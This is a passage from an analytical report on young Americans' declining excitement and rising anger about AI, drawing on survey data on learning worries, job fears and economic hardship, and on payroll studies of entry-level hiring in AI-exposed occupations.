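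Changes in who uses AI daily cannot explain much of the decline in excitement. Newer daily users may have been less excited to begin with, but moving people from one category of use to another would not change how excited Gen Z is as a whole. If each category had kept its 2025 level of excitement, the small shifts in use would have left about 37% of Gen Z excited about AI in 2026, rather than 22%. Almost all the decline must therefore have come from a change of feeling among people who use AI about equally often.

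Gallup's figures imply that excitement among people who use AI less than daily but more than never fell from about 37% in 2025 to about 19% in 2026. That is a drop of around 18 points, about the same as among daily users. The first reading is still defensible in relative terms, because daily users lost less than a third of their excitement while occasional users lost about half.

Fortune (2026) went too far in the other direction in April when it concluded that young people feel worse about AI the more they engage with it. It noted that sentiment had dropped more among daily users than among non-users. Excitement fell by 18 points among daily users, but it could not have fallen that far among non-users, because only 10% of them were excited in 2025. That share fell to 4%, a larger proportional loss than among daily users, who are still by far the most positive about AI.

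Anger followed a different course from excitement. According to the detailed findings in Gallup's report, daily users' anger and anxiety were statistically similar to their 2025 levels. But the report's closing recommendations refer to rising negative sentiment among frequent users, and Hrynowski told The 74 that heavy users are "more angry". The detailed findings are more trustworthy because they rest on a statistical test. If 18% of daily users were angry in both years, then anger among everyone else rose from about 23% to about 34%.

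But that test could have missed a real increase. Gallup's 2026 sample contains only about 350 daily users, so the margin of error on the change in the share who are angry is roughly seven points after accounting for weighting. A rise from 12% to 18% would fall within that margin. Some daily users who became angry may also have cut back on AI, in which case they would be counted among less frequent users.

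The figures are consistent with a modest version of the exposure argument, in which regular use keeps people from becoming angry even as their enthusiasm fades. They are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that hostility will go away as young people get used to AI. Between 2025 and 2026, other influences outweighed any good that familiarity did.

Young people probably kept using AI at a steady rate, even as they liked it less, because they felt they needed it. In 2026, 52% of school students said they would have to know how to use AI in further study, up from 47%, and 48% expected to need it in their careers. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Hrynowski described the level of use as a reluctant acceptance that AI is here to stay.

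### Worries about learning and thinking

Young people have many objections to AI that would remain even if their jobs were safe. The most widespread one in Gallup's survey is that AI will hinder their learning. When asked whether AI built mainly to speed up tasks would make it harder to learn in the future, 34% of Gen Z respondents said this was very likely and 46% said it was somewhat likely. But the question behind that 80% total was about the kind of AI most likely to do students' homework for them. A question about AI that explains algebra one step at a time might well have produced a lower figure.

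Pluralities also expect AI to harm their creativity (38%) and their critical thinking (42%). In 2025, 43% of daily users thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, while 33% thought it would help. Yet more than half of daily users expected AI to help them find accurate information and come up with ideas, so they seem to regard it as both useful and bad for them.

These worries explain why many young people dislike AI better than they explain why anger rose, because the expectation of harm barely grew. The share who thought AI would hurt their creativity went from 36% to 38%. For critical thinking it went from 49% to 42%, which Gallup calls no significant difference, though a fall of seven points looks larger than its published margins would allow. What did change was the belief in benefits:

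| Percentage of Gen Z who think AI will | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help them come up with new ideas | 42 | 31 |
| Help them find accurate information | 43 | 37 |
| Help them work faster | 66 | 56 |
| Help them learn faster | 53 | 46 |

Young people already saw AI's harms in 2025. A year later, fewer of them saw much benefit, which fits the sharp fall in excitement and hope. The only judgement of harm that clearly worsened was about work. Among employed members of Gen Z, 48% now think the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Those risks could include shoddy work as well as lost jobs, since 69% of these workers trust work done without AI more than work done with it.

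Teenagers give similar reasons when nobody suggests the answers to them. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 for Pew. The 26% who expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years then explained why in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories:

| Main reason for expecting a negative impact | Share of these teenagers |
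|---|---|
| Overreliance, or loss of critical thinking or creativity | 34% |
| Job loss | 25% |
| Misinformation, or not knowing what is real | 13% |
| Misuse, or AI as a threat | 13% |
| Loss of the "human factor" | 6% |
| Environmental damage | 6% |
| Harm to students or schooling | 5% |

Only 354 teenagers answered this question, so chance could explain why lost thinking came nine points ahead of lost jobs. These teenagers are about as concerned by harm to thinking as by harm to employment, and perhaps more. Some named both, including one girl who predicted that people "will be afraid to be creative" and added that AI makes people lazy and takes away jobs.

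### Art, human connection and the environment

In a Pew survey from September 2025, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Both shares were about 20 points higher than among people 65 and over. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) discusses the survey and quotes a 27-year-old woman who says she keeps AI out of her private life because she does not want her "social muscles to atrophy". Some students think less of a classmate for using AI.

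Gen Z also prefers people to AI for ordinary services. Fewer than 20% would pick AI over a human for tutoring, financial advice or customer service at the same price, according to Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). For each of the five services Gallup listed in its 2025 survey, no more than 30% of daily AI users wanted the AI version.

Young people object to AI's effect on art for several reasons. Some teenagers who refuse to use AI say that it devalues art and that its products are fake, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune (2026) summarised in May. Democracy International, a pro-democracy organisation, describes young people who fear that a flood of AI-made music will take streaming revenue from musicians. This second objection is economic, even if the people raising it don't plan to become musicians themselves.

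Stewart and Tanner cite surveys in which 54% of adults under 30 say data centres have a mostly negative effect on the environment, and 49% of Gen Z are extremely or very concerned about that effect, compared with 37% of all adults. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which 60% of about 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 wanted the industry to slow down its building of data centres.

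Majorities of young adults express worry about AI's effects on the environment or relationships when a pollster raises these subjects. But when Pew let teenagers who expected harm from AI name their own main reason, 6% mentioned the environment and 6% the human factor. The groups differ in age, and a question about the main reason leaves out secondary ones. Still, the contrast suggests that many young people hold these worries sincerely, but that for most, the worries are more likely to reinforce a dislike of AI than to start one.

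A committed minority may reject AI for these reasons alone. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a woman who left a Silicon Valley job over ethical concerns and says that everyone in her immediate circle rejects AI, apart from friends in computer science who have to use it. It also quotes an editorial in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, which argued that AI "can only degrade" education. Such circles are unusual, since four in five members of Gen Z use AI at least occasionally.

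### Differences by sex, race and age

Boys and girls in Pew's teenage survey use chatbots at similar rates and for much the same tasks. Yet 41% of boys and 30% of girls expect AI to have a positive impact on their own lives, and 35% of boys and 27% of girls expect it to have one on society, so how much they use AI cannot explain the gap. Among adults, *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* also found that women were more negative than men with similar AI use, education, income and politics. In Gallup's 2025 survey, young women were more likely to feel anxious than excited about AI, while young men were more likely to feel excited.

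Racial groups that use AI more also tend to view it more favorably. In 2026, about 60% of Asian members of Gen Z used AI at least weekly, as did 57% of Black, 52% of Hispanic and 47% of White members. In 2025, Asian and Black respondents were more often excited than anxious about AI, while White respondents were more often anxious. McClain and colleagues found that 38% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 22% of White teenagers considered chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork. Gallup's 2026 report does not break anger down by race or sex, so it is unclear whether the rise in anger was concentrated in any of these groups.

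Among adults, younger people are more negative about AI's effects, but within Gen Z the youngest are the least negative. School students use AI more than Gen Z adults do, with 56% using it at least weekly against 48%. They also worry less about its effect on learning. K-12 Dive (2026) reported that 74% of them think AI built for speed will make learning harder, compared with 83% of Gen Z adults. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* likewise found high school students less negative about AI than students in higher education.

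Pew found a wider gap between teenagers and adults under 30. Among teenagers, 31% expected AI's impact on society to be positive and 26% expected it to be negative. Among adults under 30, who answered about four months later, 14% expected a positive impact and 48% a negative one. Teenagers were more optimistic about AI's impact on themselves, with 36% expecting it to be positive and 15% negative. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents and from a different panel, which may have affected the answers, but only a very large distortion would produce a 22-point gap in pessimism.

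Hostility therefore seems to peak among people in their twenties. This is a further reason to doubt that newcomers caused the rise in Pew's under-30 bracket, since the teenagers about to enter it were less negative than the adults already there. It also counts against the idea that people born later are more hostile to AI, because today's 15-year-olds would then be the most hostile.

Some experience around the end of education may turn people against AI. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and he suspects the cause is shrinking prospects for entry-level workers. His working theory is that students near graduation consider the money and years they have put into their education and conclude that AI is about to take the job they were training for. Gallup's survey cannot test that theory because Gallup did not ask angry respondents what they were angry about.

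## The Harvard Youth Poll: money worries and fear of losing work to AI

Twice a year, the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard University polls Americans aged 18 to 29 about politics and money. In the fall of 2025 it also asked them about AI and work. Their answers can partly test Hrynowski's suspicion that shrinking job prospects are causing the anger. The poll measured economic insecurity well, but it included little about hostility. The pollsters did not ask whether AI makes people angry or does more harm than good.

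Ipsos interviewed 2,040 people for the poll from November 3 to 7, using a probability-based panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), 59% called AI a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for the outsourcing of jobs to other countries and 31% for immigration. Those totals combine "major" and "minor" threats:

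| Threat to own job prospects | Major | Minor | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26% | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| Outsourcing | 22% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| Immigration | 14% | 17% | 48% | 18% |

More than half of the people who saw AI as a threat considered it minor. AI's lead over outsourcing shrinks from 11 points to four when only "major threat" answers are counted.

Respondents were more negative when asked whether AI would create more opportunities for them or take more away. Only 14% expected to gain opportunities and 44% expected to lose them, while 17% expected no change and 23% did not know. In addition, 41% thought AI would make work less meaningful, a concern that job security would not address, while 14% thought it would make work more meaningful.

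A year later, the institute polled 2,024 people from September 30 to October 7, 2026, and 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security (*Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that more people worried about rising prices, which ranked first at 79%, and about the power of large corporations and trade wars, both at 68%.

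The questions behind the 59% in 2025 and the 64% in 2026 differ too much for the figures to show a five-point rise. In 2025 people judged the threat to their own job prospects, and in 2026 they judged what the replacement of jobs would do to their finances. A nurse might feel safe in her own work and still fear for the household budget because her husband is a translator. For the same reason, the 26% who saw a "major" threat in 2025 and the 64% who saw a "serious" one in 2026 don't show that fear more than doubled.

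### Doing worse than one's parents

The pollsters repeatedly ask respondents whether they expect to be better or worse off financially than their parents when they reach their parents' age. In fall 2026, for the first time, more young people expected to be worse off than better off. The spring figures come from Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026).

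| Harvard poll | Better off than parents | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2021 | 39% | 17% |
| Fall 2025 | 30% | 25% |
| Spring 2026 | 28% | 25% |
| Fall 2026 | 25% | 27% |

The crossing itself could be due to chance. For two answers, a and b, to the same question in a simple random sample of n people,

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

The two-point gap between 27% and 25% is within the margin of error, which is 3.1 points for a sample of 2,024 people, or about 3.8 after allowing for weighting. The evidence for a fall in optimism is stronger. The share expecting to be better off fell by five points in a year, more than the 3.9-point margin of error on that change, and by 14 points in five years.

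AI cannot have caused most of the longer decline. In 2003, when the pollsters asked only college students, 74% expected to do better than their parents, compared with 28% of students in fall 2026. But the share among all young adults was already down to 39% in fall 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and students in recent polls have been only a few points more optimistic than other young adults.

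Young people worry more about prices than about jobs. In 2025, 37% chose inflation as the economic issue the government should deal with first, while 10% chose jobs. Students nearing the job market are a partial exception. In spring 2026, 70% of those at four-year colleges thought their classmates would find it hard to get a permanent job, though the question gave "the current state of the economy" as the reason and did not mention AI.

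### Who expects AI to reduce the number of jobs?

Between about three-quarters and four-fifths of young American adults now expect AI to cut jobs in the country as a whole. Three surveys give figures by age:

| Survey in 2026 | Young adults expecting fewer jobs | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, over 20 years | 73% of ages 18–29 | 74% of ages 30–49, 72% of 50–64, 63% of 65 and over |
| Bentley-Gallup, over 10 years | 75% of ages 18–29 | 84% of ages 45–59 |
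| Quinnipiac, no time limit | 81% of Gen Z adults | 71% of Millennials, 67% of Generation X, 66% of Baby Boomers |

Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs has grown quickly among the young. McClain and Park report a rise from 61% to 73% in two years, and Gallup found one from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share of young adults expecting AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Polls differ on whether young people are now more pessimistic than older people. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that younger respondents were less likely to expect job cuts, and suggests that their greater familiarity with AI may be the reason. The safest conclusion is that young adults used to be less worried about jobs than people in mid-career and have now caught up or nearly caught up.

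Pew's figures offer some support for the idea that job fears increase concern about AI more generally. The table shows how each age group's answers changed between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The four age groups fall in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But four groups are very few, and disliking AI may make people more willing to believe that it will destroy jobs, rather than the reverse.

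The same forecast may also matter more to a younger person. Americans aged 50 to 64 are as likely as the under-30s to expect fewer jobs in 20 years, but most of them will have retired by then. A 22-year-old will be 42 and may have a mortgage to pay. This could explain why the older group is less concerned about AI, though no pollster has tested the explanation.

Quinnipiac University also asked employed people about their own jobs, and young workers were fairly calm. Although 81% of Gen Z adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, only 26% of those in work were very or somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, compared with 34% of working Millennials. The poll reached 800 workers of all ages, so the results for one generation are rough, but a 55-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

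Young people are probably calm about their current jobs because of the kind of work they do. Only 21% of employed Gen Z adults were using AI in their jobs, compared with 37% of Millennials and 39% of Generation X. Many people in their early twenties wait tables or stock shelves while they train for something else, and they fear losing the work they are training for. Harvard's question about "job prospects" captures that fear, while a question about their current job mostly misses it.

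### Hardship now and loss expected later

Economic insecurity can mean being short of money now or expecting to lose income or work later. If present hardship made young people hostile to AI, those with the least money should be the most pessimistic about how AI will affect them. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) gives results by education, and counts people as in hardship if they were struggling to make ends meet or getting by with limited financial security.

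| Fall 2025 | In hardship | AI will take opportunities away | AI will create opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in college, no degree | 53% | 42% | 11% |
| College students | 28% | 45% | 16% |
| College graduates | 32% | 49% | 18% |

People without degrees were much more often in hardship than graduates, yet graduates were more likely to expect to lose opportunities to AI. One plausible reason is that a degree tends to lead to AI-exposed occupations, where current AI systems can do or assist with many of the tasks. A junior analyst on a good salary may therefore be more exposed to AI than a roofer who is behind on his rent. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio who chose business analytics to stand out to employers, then saw AI become able to do the basic statistics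 and coding she was learning.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, however. Graduates made up about a quarter of the sample, or some 510 people, so the seven-point difference has a margin of error of about seven points. Graduates were also more likely to expect AI to create opportunities for them, and pessimists outnumbered optimists by 31 points in both groups. People without degrees were more likely to expect no change or not to know.

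So the poll does not establish that graduates are gloomier about AI. The two groups differ by 21 points in hardship but have the same balance of pessimism, which is hard to explain if being short of money is the main cause. The differences by race also fit that explanation poorly. About half of Black and Hispanic respondents reported hardship, against 39% of white respondents, yet Gallup found white members of Gen Z less favorable to AI than Black members.

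Hardship could still affect individuals. Comparing group averages can hide or even reverse the pattern within the groups, a problem statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The following two invented cases both reproduce Harvard's averages.

| Expect AI to take opportunities away | No degree | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** people in hardship | 50% | 60% |
| **Case A:** everyone else | 33% | 44% |
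| **Case B:** people in hardship | 38% | 43% |
| **Case B:** everyone else | 47% | 52% |
| Average in either case | 42% | 49% |

In case A, pessimism is 16 or 17 points higher among people in hardship within each group. Graduates are more pessimistic on average only because something else about them, such as the jobs they want, raises their pessimism by more than their lower rate of hardship reduces it. In case B, pessimism is nine points lower among people in hardship. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require the AI answers of people in and out of hardship at each level of education. Harvard IOP broke down its AI findings by education, sex and party, but not by household finances.

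Respondents differed more by party than by education. Among young Democrats, 52% expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created, compared with 37% of young Republicans.

### Poorer adults see more harm

Harvard's question was about personal opportunities. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which comes closer to hostility, and its results suggest a different pattern. These figures cover adults of all ages:

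| Household income | AI will do more harm in daily life | AI will reduce job opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 60% | 72% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 55% | 76% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 55% | 71% |
| Over $200,000 | 41% | 63% |

Poorer people were more hostile, as the hardship explanation predicts. The richest group was also the least worried about jobs, but below $200,000 greater hostility did not go with greater worry about jobs.

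Job fears and hostility to AI diverge more sharply when respondents are grouped by education and type of work. People with a four-year degree were more likely than those without to expect AI to reduce job opportunities (73% against 68%), but less likely to expect it to do more harm in daily life (51% against 58%). White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to worry that AI would make their own job obsolete (32% against 22%), but less likely to expect harm (50% against 59%). If fear for one's own job were the main source of hostility, we would expect white-collar workers to be the more hostile group.

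Income may not be the cause either. Only 11% of workers in households under $50,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 62% of those in households over $200,000. People who use AI regularly tend to think better of it, whether because using it improves their opinion or because people who already like it use it more. The hostility of poorer adults may therefore have more to do with how little they use AI at work than with how little they earn. Like Harvard's figures, these are group averages, and the same warning applies.

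Quinnipiac's results by generation also count against a purely job-based explanation. Gen Z adults were ten points more likely than Millennials to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the gap with Generation X and the Baby Boomers was wider still. But 55% of Gen Z adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, in the middle of the other three generations' range of 52% to 58%.

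### Students who change course

Some students take the threat to jobs seriously enough to act on it. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42% of bachelor's degree students, and 56% of those on two-year associate degrees, had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Of all students, 16% said they had already changed. Gallup published the results in April 2026 but surveyed the students in October 2025, before the latest rise in anger. It also used an opt-in panel and included students up to age 59, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

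Students in technology (70%) and vocational subjects (71%) were the most likely to reconsider, compared with 54% in both business and the humanities, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). This fits the idea that fear of losing work depends on the career a person has in mind. It also means the worry extends well beyond people who write software or reports for a living.

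But reconsidering a major is poor evidence of hostility. A student may leave accounting for machine learning because AI looks like a good career, and about one in seven students said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling. Men were more likely than women to have reconsidered their major (60% to 38%) and to have switched (21% to 12%), yet women were more negative in Harvard's poll, where 48% of them and 40% of men expected AI to take opportunities away.

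### What is known about individuals

The best evidence would come from asking the same people about their finances, job fears and feelings about AI, but little such evidence exists for young Americans. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes towards it. This correlation fits the economic explanation but, like the correlation between using AI and liking it, does not establish cause.

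Researchers can also build the link into their measurements by accident. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study with 6,224 respondents in several countries, uses separate personal and societal scores. The personal score averages four items, including how likely people think AI is to replace their own job within ten years and how they expect it to affect the number of jobs in their industry. The societal score averages five items, covering AI's expected effect on the economy, politics and the country in general, but also on the number and quality of jobs nationally.

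Separating the scores is better than using a single measure of "AI anxiety", but someone who expects layoffs throughout banking will therefore score high on the personal measure and probably also predict fewer jobs nationally. Any correlation between the two scores would then partly reflect the same belief counted twice. A better test would compare job threat with an attitude unrelated to employment, such as anger, and interview people again after their prospects had changed. If students who receive job offers in May are less angry about AI in June, while classmates without offers are as angry as before, that would be much stronger evidence than any survey has yet produced.

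### Is AI one target among many?

Young Americans are unhappy about many things, and their hostility to AI may have little to do with AI in particular. In the fall 2026 Harvard poll, 9% said the country was heading in the right direction, 69% were more fearful than hopeful about its future, and 49% said their finances had worsened under the current administration. A year earlier, majorities had chosen negative words to describe the Democratic Party and the Republican Party.

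*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, which Axios and the polling company Generation Lab conducted from July 29 to August 4, 2026. Almost everyone (96%) was concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities, and 78% thought it would be difficult to find a job if they were looking for one. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described young people as "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and suggested that AI is convenient to blame.

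Present hardship seems to sour people on more than AI. In Harvard's 2025 poll, 31% of young people who were struggling or getting by financially supported capitalism, compared with 54% of those doing well. The less well-off group was also more likely to say that American democracy was in trouble or had failed (70% compared with 61%). If hardship has a similar effect on opinions of AI, it may work through a general loss of faith in the economic and political system, without people ever imagining that AI could take their jobs.

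The timing is a problem for this explanation, because young people were just as pessimistic about the country in 2024 but much less hostile to AI. In an interview for *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026), Harvard's polling director, John Della Volpe, pointed out that the share of young people who thought the country was on the right course had also been 9% in the spring of 2024. Yet only 27% of young adults in that year's Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 47% in 2026. Young people's view of their own financial future did worsen over the period, so that could still be the cause.

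Young people are also selective in their pessimism. In the fall of 2025, half of them called colleges a source of strength for the country and 15% called them a threat. Asked about their job prospects, 48% said immigration was no threat at all, but only 23% said so of AI. They also distinguished among uses of AI, with 52% trusting it to help with school or work assignments and only 18% trusting it to support their mental health. General pessimism may make people quicker to think badly of AI, but it does not explain why they object to some uses and accept others.

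AI also matters much less to voters than the cost of living, which suggests that most of their discontent is not about AI. In March 2026, the Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) showed registered voters pairs of issues and asked them to pick the more important one. Voters of all ages picked the cost of living 84% of the time it came up and AI 24% of the time, and affordability was also among the top priorities of those aged 18 to 34. When asked about the risks of AI, both young voters and voters as a whole worried more about misinformation and a loss of independent thinking than about job loss.

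### Few have lost a job to AI themselves

Young people's fears of losing work to AI rarely come from personal experience. In the Axios-Generation Lab poll, 3% of respondents said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone who had. That 3% is only about 32 people, so a few careless answers could noticeably change the figure. Workers also cannot always tell why an employer let them go, and Talev notes that research suggests a smaller share of job losses from AI.

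The 24% sounds like a sign of widespread damage, but it is what one would expect even if losses were rare. Suppose that 3% of young adults have lost a job to AI and that each respondent knows the work history of nine others. If the losses are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the nine is among them is

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%

Most people know more than nine others that well. The losses may therefore be concentrated in certain trades and circles of friends, or the true share may be below 3%. Either way, one dismissal can frighten many people who have kept their jobs, and hearing that a friend's cousin lost a job may frighten them as much as a forecast on the news.

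In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. This does not necessarily contradict the Gallup and Pew trends, because the figure combines people whose comfort grew with people who felt no different, including any who were uncomfortable both times. People can also be comfortable with a tool without approving of it. A student can find a chatbot easier to use each month and, for that reason, grow more worried that an employer will choose it over her. Employment records are better evidence than opinion polls of whether employers have in fact been hiring fewer beginners.

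## Entry-level hiring: has AI taken young people's jobs?

Payroll records suggest that American employers have cut back on hiring beginners for the jobs AI does best, but have not laid off large numbers of workers. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

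The records come from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample covers firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Government surveys reach too few people to reliably track groups as small as 23-year-old programmers. Payroll records cover enough of them, and also show when each person joined or left a firm.

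### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on scores that other researchers had built from task lists to judge how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or assist with. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four count in full, two count half and four do not count, its score is (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

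The economists then sorted occupations into five groups by score. Health aides are in the least exposed group and stock clerks in the next. Software developers and customer service agents are highly exposed, and *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar 2026) lists mathematicians and proofreaders near the very top. The score measures what AI could do in principle, not whether employers use it or whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive.

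### A gap of 19%

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the ADP sample changed as follows:

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

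The study's headline figure compares the first two rows. Young people's employment is at 0.89 of its old level in exposed jobs and 1.10 in less exposed jobs. Since 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, their employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap in young people's employment between two groups of jobs. It does not mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs, and it may overstate the loss. Suppose 100 young people would have become analysts and 100 stock clerks, but five of the would-be analysts become stock clerks instead. The gap is then 1 − 95/105, or nearly 10%, although only 5% fewer young people work as analysts than otherwise would have, because those five also enlarge the comparison group.

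### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

A gap like this can appear even if no employer uses AI. For example, a software firm might lose a large customer and cut its young staff by 20% in every role, while a delivery firm does well and increases its young staff by 10%.

| Young employees | Exposed jobs, before | Exposed jobs, after | Other jobs, before | Other jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
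| Delivery firm | 20 | 22 | 100 | 110 |
| Both firms | 120 | 102 | 120 | 126 |

Together, the firms have 102 young people in exposed jobs and 126 in other jobs, a gap of 19%. But within each firm, both kinds of job changed by the same percentage, so a comparison inside firms correctly gives a gap of zero. If the software firm had also used AI to do some of the work and kept only 72 young people in exposed jobs instead of 80, the comparison would show a gap of 10% in that firm.

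Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran such a comparison separately for each age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 7% in the most exposed group of occupations and about 11% in the second most exposed group, relative to the least exposed group in the same firm. The estimates for older workers were much smaller or positive. So a good part of the raw gap, but not all of it, seems to come from which firms young people work for.

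The within-firm result is also less stable than the raw one. The 2025 version of the study used stricter rules about which firms to include and put the relative fall in the most exposed jobs at about 11%. The same rules give about 5% on the newer data, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12%.

The method also cannot remove the effect of a shock that hits only some jobs within a firm. If high interest rates lead the software firm to cancel new products, it needs fewer junior programmers but just as many cleaners, and the result looks like an effect of AI. Cancelled products should threaten older programmers' jobs too, but their employment has held up, which counts against this explanation. The comparison with older programmers cannot rule out causes that particularly affect young people in exposed jobs, such as the difficulty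 of training beginners who work from home.

### Fewer hires, and mostly where AI automates

Young people have lost ground in the job market because firms are hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed for workers of every age. Among young people, the departure rate fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Mass layoffs would have raised it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one partial exception, a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates. There has been little effect on base pay.

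Their most direct evidence that AI is a cause comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands a task over to Claude or works on it with Claude. Occupations where users hand over more tasks have lost young workers, with employment at ages 22 to 25 about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. The link weakens steadily with age and almost disappears among workers over 40. Collaborative use has no clear link to young people's employment and a small positive link to older workers' employment.

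Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Still, the data describe the users of one product. Meng and Chen found that a similar comparison in a government survey gave a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Why the national figures look calm

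The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for signs of disruption across the whole workforce and found little. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, its researchers reported that the labour market remained broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They used a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has shifted since a starting date. If programmers fall from 10% to 8% of workers, nurses rise from 10% to 12% and nothing else changes, the index is 2%. This means that 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

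The mix of jobs has been changing slightly faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes the researchers as saying that this acceleration "predates the widespread introduction of AI". An October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

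These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no general loss of jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs amounts to about 0.6% of all workers (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which would barely show in an index of the entire workforce.

A harder objection is that the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew only about two points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ADP data, the gap over the same years was 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They disagree mainly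 about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. The 19% figure therefore should not be applied to all young Americans, though the decline in office industries looks real.

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked at whether workplaces had actually adopted AI instead of using a theoretical score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national-level research from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. Meng and Chen add that the Danish work found no decline among early-career workers tied specifically to AI adoption.

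The Danish results are the strongest contrary evidence because they concern employers who use AI. But employers who adopt AI may already have been planning to grow, which would hide job losses. Firms that have not adopted it may also be hiring less in anticipation. And the Danish results may not apply to the United States, where Meng and Chen cite a study that found slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. The safety report describes similar findings for British firms with high exposure to AI.

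### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

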